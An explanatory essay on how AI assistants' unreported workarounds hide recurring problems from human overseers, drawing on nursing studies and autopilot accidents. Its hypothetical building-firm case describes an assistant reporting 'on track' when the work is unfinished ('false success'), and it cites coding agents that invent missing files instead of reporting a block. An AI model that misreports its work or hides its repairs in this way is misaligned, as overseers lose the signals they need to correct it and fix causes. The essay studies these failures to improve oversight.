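# How invisible coordination work by AI assistants hides failures from human oversight

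## What is coordination work, and why does it go unnoticed?

Coordination work means fitting tasks, people and schedules together, and getting them back on track after a surprise. It includes chasing late replies, rescheduling meetings, and correcting the wrong address on an order and letting the customer know. Secretaries, nurses and junior managers have long done much of this work. AI assistants with access to a person's email and calendar now do some of it too, usually in the background, and they don't have to mention it afterwards. This saves time for the people they work for, but the better an assistant handles recurring problems, the less those people may hear about them, even though they are often the only ones who could remove the causes.

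### Work that holds other work together

Sociologists call coordination work "articulation work", after the kind of joint that lets separate parts move together. The American sociologist Anselm Strauss distinguished it from production work in the mid-1980s, in an essay on the division of labour and in a book on medical work written with three colleagues. Taking an X-ray is production work, while making sure that the patient, the porter and the machine are all free at three o'clock is articulation work. So is whatever staff do when the porter doesn't come. Elihu Gerson and Susan Leigh Star brought the idea into research on office computing in 1986. In *Taking CSCW seriously*, Schmidt and Bannon (1992) then urged it on the young field of computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), which studies and designs software for people who work together. They argued that problems of articulation work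 decide whether a large system succeeds in everyday use, but that research on small groups had given them little attention.

The usual definition of articulation work stresses surprise. *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work* (Bowker and Star, 1999) describes it as work done in real time to get things "back on track in the face of the unexpected". In their example, the host of a talk has forgotten to order a projector, and somebody has to print and assemble a handout in a hurry. Everyone does some of this work, but head nurses, secretaries, parents and air traffic controllers do a great deal. *Always Articulating* (Sawyer and Tapia, 2006) defines it more briefly as "work that enables other work".

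Articulation work responds to the unexpected, so no plan can list it beforehand. The plan for the talk lists the speaker and perhaps the projector, but not the handout. Bowker and Star, drawing on Kjeld Schmidt and Carla Simone, add that managing articulation work can itself become articulation work, without end. For example, moving one meeting means asking six people, two of whom must then move something else.

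*Collaborative Activity and Technological Design* (Heath and Luff, 1991) studied coordination work in the line control rooms of the London Underground. A controller manages the train schedule, and an assistant in the same room tells waiting passengers when to expect the next train. *Control Rooms*, an online account of such studies, lists the main equipment: audio and video links, a strip of lights that shows the trains' progress, and a paper timetable that serves as a basic plan. Some of the coordination between the two people does not go through this equipment. AcaWiki's page on the paper retells an episode from the fieldwork in which a crisis has begun on the line while the controller is on the phone and not paying attention to it. The assistant glances rapidly back and forth between the line display and a monitor, hoping the controller will notice.

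Suppose the controller does look up and acts in time. The glance leaves no record, and job descriptions probably don't mention it. A manager who reads the punctuality figures the next morning sees an ordinary day, although the controller saw the work plainly from a few feet away.

### How work drops out of sight

In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, the founding paper on this question, Star and Strauss (1999) wrote that "no work is inherently either visible or invisible". They argued that people see work only through indicators, such as straining muscles, finished artefacts or a changed state of affairs. Which indicators count depends on the setting, and people negotiate over them.

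One of their cases comes from Mary Kathleen Driscoll's study of a convent. Believers outside ask the nuns to pray for the sick and the troubled, and there is always a waiting list. As the nuns age, they give up scrubbing floors and ironing vestments, and some can no longer leave their beds. But they can pray as long as their minds are clear, and the list gets shorter. People inside the convent see the shorter list as evidence of work that everyone values. A visitor who didn't know about the list would see old women with nothing useful to do.

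The same thing happens in offices. Star and Strauss describe a consultant or manager who comes to slim down an organisation and finds the secretaries chatting with one another and with customers, apparently not working. But while chatting, the secretaries exchange information about their bosses that helps those bosses communicate smoothly. They also build the network of favours that gets unusual requests through quickly, and they hold off tiresome customers. A firm that stops the chatting may have problems for years afterwards without realising why.

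Work can go unnoticed in several ways, depending on whether people overlook the worker or the work itself. In domestic service, the employer sees the clean house but overlooks the cleaner. When the sociologist Judith Rollins took jobs as a maid for her research, an employer and her son talked in front of her as intimately as if they were alone. People do notice nurses, but they take what nurses do for granted as part of the care they expect, and hospitals used to routinely throw away the nursing notes once the patient had gone home.

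Indirect measures of productivity can hide both workers and their work when the people using them to allocate money have never seen the workplace and know nothing else about it. Yrjö and Ritva Engeström found a milder case among cleaners in Finnish companies, where the standard for good cleaning was based on visible dirt and a fixed number of rounds, neither of which is a good guide to bacteria or air quality. Performers deliberately keep their effort out of sight. Audiences hear a concert without the hours of practice, and readers of a scientific journal see the result without most of the failed attempts.

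Star and Strauss also include the workarounds that people develop at their own desks without anyone else knowing. They do not conclude that all of this work should be made visible, since exposure can bring surveillance.

Their indicators were those of human work, and an AI assistant gives off fewer of them. A manager whose secretary spends the morning rescuing a schedule can hear the phone calls and notice that lunch came late. Software has no straining muscles to observe, so the manager sees only the finished artefact and the changed state of affairs. After a successful repair, the state of affairs looks just as it would have if nothing had gone wrong. The manager can learn more only from a message or a log that somebody decided to build. The claim that no work is invisible by nature therefore holds for software as well, because designers choose which of an assistant's actions are visible,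 and to whom.

### What AI assistants do in late 2026

Star and Strauss warned in the 1990s that technical help only shifts work, sometimes to the machine and just as often to other people. An AI agent can take over a good deal of the improvising that people mostly had to do themselves at the time.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines an AI agent as a system that observes an environment and acts on it, often to achieve a specified goal. The agents discussed here, also called assistants, are built on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Software connects the model to tools, such as a calendar, email or a code editor, so that it can act towards a goal a person has given it.

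It matters a good deal that a person is relying on the agent. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents goes wrong, uses the term "delegated agent" for one that acts on a user's behalf with that user's expectations at stake. Research on such agents is still thin. Of the 214 research artefacts the study sorted, 20 dealt with delegated agents, 146 dealt with language models where no user's expectations were at stake, and 48 came from fields such as aviation psychology, which study similar failures in systems other than language models.

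The products have moved faster than the research. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. Users assign work to a Dot by text message or through Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026). The Dot can then keep track of a project, prepare for an appointment or follow up on a to-do list, using any apps the user has given it access to. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered Dots on its more expensive plans, then extended them on December 2 to subscribers who pay $20 a month and to users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative.

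Meta's rival product is Muse, which Forlini describes as popular. In *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, Parvez (2026) found that both products can access a user's emails, logins and calendar events.

These are roughly a secretary's tasks. Erickson, Danis and colleagues (2008) studied administrative assistants and the people they work for, and remarked that researchers had given this most typical form of assistance almost no attention.

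The overseer is the person responsible for noticing and correcting what an agent does wrong, whether a user, a manager or an auditor. For a Dot, this is normally the user. To give users some protection, OpenAI has Dots ask before taking sensitive actions. Forlini's examples are changing a password, permanently deleting data and installing software. Users can also add their own rules. Otherwise, a Dot contacts the user only when something needs their review or attention.

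That last condition causes the difficulty. The safeguards target single actions that could do damage, and chasing a reply or moving a meeting does none. Once the agent has got round an obstacle, the obstacle no longer needs anyone's attention in the ordinary sense. The sociologist Everett Hughes often observed that one person's emergency is another person's routine. Something that would alarm a manager may be routine for the assistant, such as sending the third reminder of the morning. An agent can therefore follow all its instructions without its overseer learning of any obstacle it met.

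Test scores do not fill the gap. OpenAI uses an evaluation called LifeVal to track how well agents perform. Forlini writes that it covers errands such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. Such a score is useful for comparing models, but it is also the kind of abstract indicator that worried Star and Strauss, because readers see neither the errand nor what went wrong while the agent was doing it.

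### The supplier who confirms late

In a hypothetical case, a project manager at a small building firm needs a supplier to confirm every Monday what it will deliver the next week, so that she can use the information in her Tuesday planning meeting. The confirmations keep arriving late. Her AI assistant can use her email and calendar, and she has given it a general instruction to keep the project moving. It sends the supplier's clerk two reminders, moves the planning meeting to Thursday, and tells the client that everything is on track.

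The supplier confirms late simply because it settles its delivery schedule on Tuesday afternoons, so nobody there could ever have met the Monday deadline. The clerk who gets the reminders doesn't know what the deadline is for. If the manager knew all this, she could fix the problem in a minute by permanently moving her meeting to Thursdays.

Suppose first that the confirmation comes in on Wednesday, the dates fit the plan, and the assistant then writes to the client, so its message is true. This is an unreported repair, meaning a fix or workaround that succeeds but that nobody who could remove the cause hears about. The clerk heard about it but cannot move the manager's meeting. If the assistant had added one line telling the manager that this was the fifth late confirmation in a row, the repair would have worked just as well and would have been reported.

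If the supplier has not confirmed, or has confirmed a date too late for the job, and the client still gets the same message, that is false success. The agent has presented failed or unfinished work as done. False success is one form of silent failure, a failure that produces no usable signal for anyone who could act on it.

The two weeks look the same to the manager. Each has a meeting on Thursday, a reassuring email in the sent folder and a contented client. If she looks only at results, she will accept both weeks, but she will be making a different mistake in each.

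In a false success, she mistakes a report of the result for the result itself. The project is in a bad state, and she could find this out by ringing the supplier or asking to see the confirmation. If she does neither, the failure will still come out when the lorry doesn't arrive, but late and perhaps at the client's expense.

An unreported repair also passes the better check. The confirmation exists, the date is right and the lorry comes, so she finds no fault however hard she inspects the outcome. But the outcome does not show her how many reminders were needed, how far the meeting slipped, or that the same thing happened the week before. It also does not show the loss of two days that might have been useful for dealing with some other surprise, at least until the supplier is four days late instead of two.

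Fixing one problem can therefore leave the other in place. Suppose a false "on track" message embarrasses the manager in front of the client, and she starts insisting on seeing every confirmation before any message goes out. She will very likely catch the next false one. But she will still learn nothing about the supplier's Tuesday afternoons, because in that case every confirmation she inspects will be genuine.

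Timing can blur the line between the two. The assistant might write to the client on Monday, before the supplier has replied, and present unfinished work as settled. If the supplier then confirms a suitable date on Wednesday, the message has come true by luck, and the week looks like any other successful repair. Only someone who compares when the assistant wrote to the client with when the supplier replied can tell that the assistant had no grounds for its message until Wednesday.

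## How do unreported repairs keep an organisation from learning?

The assistant's repair does the building firm very little harm in any single week. The harm comes from repetition, because the supplier will be late again next Monday and the manager still has no reason to move her meeting. The best-known study of how this happens among people is *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003), which drew on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals and on later interviews with twelve nurses. It examined what nurses do when something gets in the way of their work, and whether the hospital learns from it.

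### Fetching the linen and leaving the shortage

The first hospital was a small community hospital near the researchers' offices that was already trying to change how it worked. The researchers chose the others for excellent nursing, by asking nursing boards for referrals and searching the literature for hospitals with a national reputation. The sample therefore doesn't represent average hospitals, but bad nursing is an unlikely explanation for the results. The first hospital supplied about a third of the observation hours and another only ninety minutes, although Tucker and Edmondson judged the first to be in the middle of the range, both in its problems and in how nurses responded.

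They counted 194 failures, about one every 74 minutes. Of these, 166 were what they called problems, in which a nurse couldn't do a task as planned because something she needed was missing, late or broken, or because something was in the way. The other 28 were errors, in which somebody did a task wrongly or needlessly and could have avoided this with information that already existed. One patient, for example, went through the whole preparation for a colonoscopy before the specialist looked at her case and cancelled it. People don't notice their own errors while making them, but they are well aware of problems, so the nurses knew a great deal about what was wrong with their hospitals.

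One night, a nurse on a cancer ward ran out of clean linen. She walked to another unit and took several sets from its stock so that her colleagues would have some too. It took a few minutes and cost almost nothing, and her patients got clean beds. "Working around problems is just part of my job," she told the researchers. Nurses at other hospitals said they often had supplies like this sent over by taxi.

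Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem solving. The worker gets what she needs to finish the task and does nothing about the cause. In second-order problem solving, she also acts on the cause, for instance by telling the department responsible, raising it with a manager or suggesting a change. Because nurses have so little time, the researchers counted anything that drew attention to the problem as second-order. Even by this measure, nurses went beyond a patch for only 7% of the problems, or about a dozen. PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, a summary for practitioners, adds that an earlier paper by Tucker and colleagues found only one case in which somebody changed the system.

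Second-order problem solving can be as quick as a phone call. An inexperienced intensive-care nurse moved a sleeping two-year-old to the cancer ward and left him on his specialised bed. When intensive care asked for the bed back, the cancer nurse not only returned it but also rang the other unit's manager to explain what had happened, so that the manager could talk to the inexperienced nurse. She began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble, which suggests that such calls were unusual.

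The linen nurse's repair left the other unit with less linen, and the people who supply linen didn't learn of the problem. The problem was typical, since 91% of the problems came from a breakdown in passing information or materials to the nurse, so the cause often lay in another department. When nurses did need help, they tended to ask people they were close to instead of those best placed to correct the problem. They did this for 42% of the problems and did the opposite for only 7%. Asking a friend protected a nurse's reputation for coping and put off unpleasant encounters with doctors and managers, but the friend usually couldn't remove the cause.

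A first-order fix that works is an unreported repair. In the supplier example, a one-line message to the manager would have made the fix second-order.

On average, nurses lost 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift to failures that the hospital could have removed. Tucker and Edmondson estimated that this cost a 200-bed hospital $256,000 a year in nursing time. They based this on 8% of a shift, though 33 minutes is closer to 7%.

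### A balance that wears people out

The nurses were diligent and cared about their patients. Nine out of ten of those observed for an entire shift stayed an average of 45 minutes afterwards, without pay, to finish caring for their patients. Tucker and Edmondson blame three things that hospitals regard as strengths. Nurses learn to take personal responsibility for whatever goes wrong in front of them. Hospitals staff their wards efficiently, which leaves no time to find causes. Managers step back from daily work in the name of empowerment, even though they have the standing to raise problems with other departments.

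The two researchers combine these observations in a feedback model. An obstacle, such as the missing linen, prompts a first-order repair, which removes the obstacle if it succeeds. Organisational researchers call this a balancing loop because each disturbance triggers a response that cancels it, as when a thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room.

The repair also makes second-order work less likely. It uses up time that the nurse might have spent finding out why the linen ran out. Seven of nine nurses also said they felt gratified when they found a way round an obstacle, and a nurse who feels competent and self-sufficient has less reason to involve anyone else. With less second-order work, the cause remains and the obstacle comes back.

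In the model, constant patching tires and frustrates nurses, who gradually burn out and in some cases eventually leave. Burned-out nurses are even less likely to try to fix the cause of a problem, so more causes remain and there is more to patch.

This is why Tucker and Edmondson call the balance illusory. On any given night the ward seems to be coping, because someone deals with each problem and the patients get their care. Meanwhile the causes remain, and the people who make up for them are wearing out. The observations support the earlier steps in this explanation well. The link to burnout is weaker, because it rests on interviews with nurses and on other research into staff turnover. The researchers did not follow any ward over the years to see whether it declined.

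Management often makes the pattern worse. Of the nurses interviewed, 70% believed their manager expected them to get through the daily disruptions on their own. One said that if she brought her manager a small problem, the answer would be "Solve it yourself". A manager like that will hear about few small problems and may conclude that there aren't many. Tucker and Edmondson think silence more often means that managers aren't present or receptive enough to hear about problems.

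They therefore question what managers usually praise, and set out the kind of employee who would help the organisation learn:

| Situation | Employee managers usually praise | Employee who helps the organisation learn |
|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | Makes do without bothering anyone | "Noisy complainer": makes do, then tells the manager and the supply department |
| A colleague makes a mistake | Quietly corrects it | "Nosy troublemaker": corrects it and lets the colleague know, without blame |
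| The employee makes a mistake | Gives the impression of never making any | "Self-aware error-maker": tells others so they can learn from it |
| Something could work better | Accepts how things are done | "Disruptive questioner": asks why it is done that way |

The noisy complainer still fetches the linen, because complaining while leaving patients in dirty beds would help nobody. But unlike the quiet employee, she risks looking like someone who can't cope.

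### What managers already know

In *Operational Failures and Interruptions in Hospital Nursing*, Tucker and Spear (2006) measured the same kind of work more closely. Tucker followed 11 nurses at six hospitals and recorded their work minute by minute. The nurses met an average of 8.4 failures per eight-hour shift. A typical task lasted 3.1 minutes, and people interrupted them mid-task about eight times a shift. The fieldwork seems to overlap with the earlier study's, since both papers list exactly 9 hours and 11 minutes at a children's hospital. The 2006 paper is therefore better read as a closer look at the same wards than as independent confirmation.

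In the accompanying survey, Tucker and Spear asked nurses and managers in 48 units how often five common kinds of failure occurred. Nurses reported 4.5 on their last shift, while managers estimated 5.7 per shift. An observer had counted 6.4 failures of these kinds. Only about a quarter of recipients replied, but the answers give no sign that managers thought their wards ran smoothly. If anything, the managers' estimate was closer to the observer's count than the nurses' was.

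So managers can know that things keep going wrong and still not learn anything they can use. To fix the linen shortage, somebody has to know which ward ran out and on which night, and then find out why.

Once someone looks into a problem, the fix may be simple. Tucker and Spear describe nurses in a Pittsburgh hospital system who kept losing time searching for the keys to the narcotics. They worked out a secure way for each nurse to carry a key during the shift, which saved an estimated 2,900 nursing hours a year at one 350-bed hospital.

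### Does reporting lead to fixes?

One remedy is to have staff report the problems they fix, and many hospitals already have a system for this. In *Fix and forget or fix and report*, Hewitt and Chreim (2015) interviewed 40 staff at a Canadian teaching hospital about how they used theirs. Most fixed problems without reporting them. One educator described nurses who opened five or six dry alcohol swabs and kept going until they found a wet one. Eventually somebody asked why the swabs were dry. Another nurse said that reporting every near miss would mean drowning in paperwork.

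Staff also had two reasons for not reporting, which together could excuse leaving almost any fault unreported. They saw a fault that affected one patient as a one-off, and a fault that happened all the time as part of working in a big hospital. One resident said that X-ray requests constantly got lost and nobody ever reported it, although the losses delayed treatment.

Lack of time was a large part of why nurses left problems unreported. In the Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem*, Tucker said that even a two-minute call about a problem was a deliberate trade-off for a nurse, and that documenting one could take seven minutes. Stevens and Ferrer (2016), in *Real-Time Reporting of Small Operational Failures in Nursing Care*, made reporting easier by giving nurses a pocket card on which to jot down each failure. The 160 nurses recorded 2,391 failures over 429 shifts, still only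 about half the rate an observer had found. The failures were so varied that the ten most common on any one unit made up less than half of its total, so even ten good fixes would have left most failures unresolved. Stevens and Ferrer worried about "improvement fatigue", but had time to see how units responded in only two cases.

*The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2013) reports a much stronger test, in which American hospitals were chosen at random for an 18-month programme. Senior managers visited wards, watched the work, asked staff about safety problems and met to decide what to do. The hospitals listed 1,245 problems. The average work area identified 19 and acted on 11. But nurses in these areas came to rate their hospital's progress on quality and safety 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale than nurses in similar areas at hospitals without the programme.

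Tucker and Singer suspect the damage came from asking about problems and then not dealing with enough of them. One emergency department spent a whole meeting ranking its problems and solved none of them. By contrast, managers of a surgical ward saw that its medication room was too small for two nurses to work in at once and moved it to a larger room. Among the areas that ranked their problems, those that put easy fixes first improved more, while solving the most serious problems made no clear difference. Areas also did better when a senior manager took responsibility for the fixes. These comparisons are less certain than the main result because the hospitals chose their own approach and only 24 areas ranked their problems. The main result also rests on nurses' opinions, because the hospitals would not share their incident records.

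The result fits the feedback model quite well. Tucker and Edmondson argued that staff stop raising problems when nothing comes of it, and one nurse told them that colleagues used to suggest changes but no longer bothered. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, a survey of healthcare staff, found a similar frustration. Among staff who criticised how their organisation handled reports, the most common complaint was that reporting rarely led to concrete changes.

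Some evidence suggests that organisations do respond to incident reports. In *Planned improvement actions based on patient safety incident reports in Estonian hospitals*, Uibu, Põlluste and colleagues (2023) found that 83% of 1,973 reports had an improvement action on file, although an action on file may be no more than a plan. Even action may not remove the cause. When Tucker and Singer had nurses rate the fixes in their study, the average was 5.9 on a scale where 10 meant that the problem would not come back.

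### An assistant that doesn't get tired

Research on AI agents is only partly comparable to the case of the missing linen. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) withheld facts that coding agents needed for their tasks. The agents usually carried on anyway, inventing a missing file or guessing a value. How often they said they were blocked ranged from never to every trial, depending on the model. Unlike the nurse, who came back with real linen, these agents produced wrong work. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) found a similar problem in agents that install software, which usually built a stand-in for a package they couldn't get. Neither study measured how often an agent mentions a repair that worked.

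What follows is therefore inference from the hospital studies. The first part of the feedback model applies easily to AI assistants. An assistant meets an obstacle, works around it, and meets it again because nobody has dealt with the cause. But an assistant doesn't get tired, so the burnout at the end of the model may never happen. Burnout is harmful, but it eventually gives managers visible signs of a supply problem, such as sick leave and resignations. The building firm's assistant could send two reminders every Monday for years without producing any such sign. On a flat monthly subscription, the extra work might not even show up on a bill.

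The other difference is more hopeful. An assistant can write a line to the manager in seconds, so lack of time, the nurses' best excuse, doesn't stop it from reporting every fault. But it still may not report them. In *The Impact of Workaround Difficulty on Frontline Employees' Response to Operational Failures*, researchers secretly removed two supplies that nurses needed for a laboratory task. Nurses who had to go further for replacements were more likely to suggest improvements, though they were also less likely to use a workaround that followed the rules. If easy workarounds also make assistants less likely to suggest improvements, which is far from certain, they may report little, because sending another reminder is so easy for them.

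If an assistant does report everything, the people who have to act on the reports become short of time instead, as has already happened in software security. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used curl project, describes AI-written reports of flaws as easy to generate and hard to process. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that assessing one takes hours to days, even now that most of the reports are good. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects.

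A late supplier takes far less work to assess than a security flaw, but a manager who gets forty notes a week about problems like this could still end up spending her time ranking them, as the emergency department did in its meeting. One note saying that the supplier has been late five weeks running and that a Thursday meeting would solve it would help her more.

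## Why can a system that corrects itself fail without warning?

The supplier in the example is late by about the same amount every week, so two reminders and a postponed meeting are always enough. Other faults get worse over time. If the correction grows with the fault, the result stays the same until the correction reaches its limit, and someone who looks only at the result can't tell a small fault from a large one. Some of the best-documented cases come from aviation, because flight recorders log the correction as well as its effect.

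### The 747 that kept its wings level

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was flying at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco. *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP, N4522V* (1986), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the timings of what happened next.

Turbulence made the airspeed fluctuate, so the automatic controls reduced the thrust of all four engines and then raised it again. Three engines responded, but the outer right engine barely did, and about a minute and a half later it went out. An aircraft with more thrust on the left than on the right tends to turn and roll to the right. The autopilot countered this by turning the control wheel to the left. It could not use the rudder, which pilots normally use against uneven thrust.

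| Time | Control wheel | Wings |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | About 7° left | About 2° down on the left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | About 3° down on the left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° down on the left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° down on the right |
| 10:14:50 | About 20° left | 64° down on the right |

In the first 73 seconds shown in the table, the correction more than tripled while the angle of the wings changed by about one degree. Then the autopilot reached the limit of the correction it could make. The aircraft was still losing speed, and it began to roll to the right. The captain disconnected the autopilot at about 10:14:50, and his first control movements probably made things worse. The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control. It lost large parts of its tail,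 but only two people suffered serious injuries.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman made this accident a standard example of automation that hides trouble. His paper *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) describes a slow loss of power that the autopilot offset. In Norman's account, by the time the autopilot reached its limit, the crew had too little time to find the cause. According to the NTSB, however, the flight engineer had told the captain that the engine had failed, and the crew were trying to restart it. The NTSB judged that they had more than enough time to prevent the accident. Crews on two flights in the preceding days had lost thrust on the same engine and continued safely to their destinations.

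The captain had been trained to apply rudder and disconnect the autopilot as soon as an engine failed, but he applied no rudder and left the autopilot on for about two minutes after the failure. He was watching the falling airspeed and didn't look at the instrument next to it, which showed the roll. The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to this lapse in monitoring, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. It also concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

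The crew therefore knew about the fault, but not how large the correction had become or that it had reached its limit. Similarly, a manager might know that a supplier is often late without knowing that her assistant has used up every spare day in the schedule.

### What a copilot would have said

Norman's second case comes from a captain's voluntary report to a NASA safety database in 1987. Soon after a three-engined airliner levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that the fuel level in tank 3 was falling, although he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. The captain sent him into the cabin to look at the wing. While he was away, the captain saw that the control wheel had turned to the right, and told the first officer to switch off the autopilot. The aircraft immediately began to roll. The second officer came back and said that fuel was streaming from the wing. By then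 the two sides were about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and until it was switched off, the autopilot had been compensating without alerting the crew.

The wheel had been turning slowly in front of the pilots, but neither noticed it until the second officer mentioned the gauge. Norman later took part in an informal rerun of the incident in a NASA simulator, where the second officer also missed the wheel, even though he had read the report. The autopilot's correction was visible in both cockpits, but that wasn't enough to make anyone look at it.

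The third case involved no automation. In 1979, a commuter aircraft was flying too low as it came in to land on Cape Cod. The first officer said so, and the captain didn't reply. The captain was also the president of the airline, had only just hired the first officer, and hardly ever replied to such calls. This time he was incapacitated, and the aircraft crashed. Norman uses the case to argue that people lose track of a system when whoever is controlling it, whether a machine or a captain, gives them no continual feedback, and that automation itself isn't to blame.

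He then asks the reader to imagine a captain who hands control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. As one engine weakened or one wing grew lighter, the first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The first officer wouldn't need to know the cause, just as the second officer in the fuel case didn't know it when he made the remark that started the search.

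According to Norman, machines don't make such remarks because feedback looks like an extra to their designers. A designer building a device to keep an aircraft level has finished when the aircraft stays level, and the device works just as well without showing how hard it is working.

The comparison with a copilot is persuasive, but Norman offered it as a thought experiment that he still planned to test. His Cape Cod case also counts somewhat against it, because people don't always speak up. When United Airlines had captains feign incapacity in a simulator, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member took between thirty seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it. The nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study also usually fixed problems and said nothing. Norman's copilot speaks up because a good crew routinely talks about the state of the aircraft,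 but an assistant, human or artificial, may have no such routine.

In 1989, Norman wrote that nobody knew how to build a machine that could notice any kind of unusual compensation and mention it as naturally as a colleague would. That difficulty has largely gone away. An AI assistant that sends five reminders in a week when it used to send two can easily say so, if something prompts it to compare the two weeks.

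### Ice on the wing

On 9 January 1997, a Comair flight was approaching Detroit through cloud and snow on autopilot. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), the wings of the twin-propeller Embraer had probably gathered a layer of rough ice that may have been too thin for the pilots to see. Air traffic control told them to slow to 150 knots and turn left. The aircraft began to bank too far. As the bank passed 23 degrees, the autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to oppose the roll, according to *Embraer EMB-120RT*, a summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

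For some seconds, the pilots had little to see, because the wheel had moved by no more than ten degrees and the bank was only slightly steeper than in a normal turn. They were attending to their airspeed. Then the autopilot disconnected automatically, as designed, with the aircraft banked more than 45 degrees. This removed the correction that had been opposing the roll, and the aircraft rolled almost upside down. The pilots reacted within a second, but they were only about 4,000 feet up, and all 29 people on board died.

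The NTSB found no sign that the autopilot had malfunctioned. Simulator tests showed that pilots could have prevented the loss of control up to the moment the autopilot disconnected. The investigators concluded that if the crew had been flying by hand, they would probably have felt the growing force needed to hold the turn. They compared the accident with an incident on a Westair flight in the same type of aircraft. The Westair pilots felt a shudder, switched off the autopilot themselves and recovered after dropping 600 feet. The comparison is imperfect because the Westair pilots had also turned on their de-icing equipment and had been flying too slowly for minutes rather than seconds.

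The autopilot was only one factor in the accident. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB doesn't mention the autopilot and blames the FAA for inadequate standards on flight in icing conditions. This type of aircraft had already had six icing incidents. About a year before the accident, an FAA engineer reviewed them in a draft report and recognised that an engaged autopilot hid the feel of ice from the pilots, but the FAA did not act on that part of the report.

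### Taking over when things have already gone wrong

The pilots of both aircraft got control back at a very bad moment. Two years before the 747 accident, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why this tends to happen, writing mainly about industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which is usually watching the automatic equipment and taking over when it can't cope.

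An operator who takes over only in an emergency starts when something is already wrong, so the usual actions may not work. They need more skill than usual but may have less, because they are out of practice. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to step in at once doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information.

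Telling people to watch more carefully doesn't solve this. Experiments on vigilance had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Even an attentive person may have nothing to see. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting each change, so that a trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control. She therefore wanted automatic equipment to detect unusual movements as well as counteract them. She also argued that it should "fail obviously", since a machine whose performance declines gradually is harder to monitor.

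The project manager at the building firm would face a milder version of this. Suppose the client rings on a Friday because nothing has arrived. The manager is able to run the project, but she doesn't know which deliveries the assistant has already moved, what it has promised to whom, or which supplier has stopped answering. She has a much better chance of catching up than a crew in a rolling aircraft, because she can read the sent emails and probably has hours rather than seconds.

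### Thirty repairs a week

The 747 accident fits a general pattern from resilience engineering, the study of how systems cope with surprises. Woods and Branlat call this pattern decompensation in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*. At first, the system compensates for a growing disturbance and its results hold steady. When it runs out of capacity to adapt, performance collapses, sometimes within moments.

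The useful measure is therefore the system's remaining capacity, or margin, meaning how much more trouble it can absorb before the trouble shows in its results. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, points out that capacity used on current trouble is not available for the next event. Woods adds that when people keep filling the gaps, others can easily miss the need for spare capacity and cut it. At the building firm, a manager who sees no problems might promise the client earlier dates, which would remove the days her assistant has been using to absorb late deliveries.

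Suppose the assistant can repair 30 faults a week, such as late confirmations, double bookings and wrong delivery addresses, and the number of faults doubles every week.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Faults repaired | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Failures the manager sees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Margin | 25 | 20 | 10 | −10 |

For three weeks, the manager sees no failures, although the number of faults quadruples. In the fourth week, she sees ten failures, and it looks to her as if something has just broken. She would have known earlier if she had seen the margin. By the third week, it was down to 10, and faults had just risen by 10, so another rise of the same size would have used it up.

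The assistant is still well worth having. Without it, she would have had 75 failures over the four weeks instead of ten, but five of them would have come in the first week, when there was plenty of time to find out why.

The sudden jump comes from assuming a fixed limit. If the assistant instead repairs 95% of faults, however many there are, visible failures rise in proportion to faults, without a collapse. Twenty faults in a week leave one visible failure on average, and 40 leave two. Because 20 extra faults add only one visible failure, the manager could easily mistake the change for bad luck. If each repair succeeds or fails independently, about two in five weeks with 40 faults would have one visible failure or none, and about one in four weeks with 20 faults would have two or more. The manager would need many weeks of records to be confident that anything had changed.

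A real assistant might combine the two, missing a few faults at any load and many more once it runs short of something. The shortage is often outside the software. A program can send a thousand reminders, but the supplier's clerk can't answer them all, and a planning meeting can't move past the day the work starts. The number 30 stands for limits like these. A real limit is unlikely to be so exact or constant, since one late delivery of roof beams may take up more slack than a dozen wrong addresses. The illustration also assumes that repairs never cause new faults, that no work carries over into the next week, and that nobody tells the manager about the repairs.

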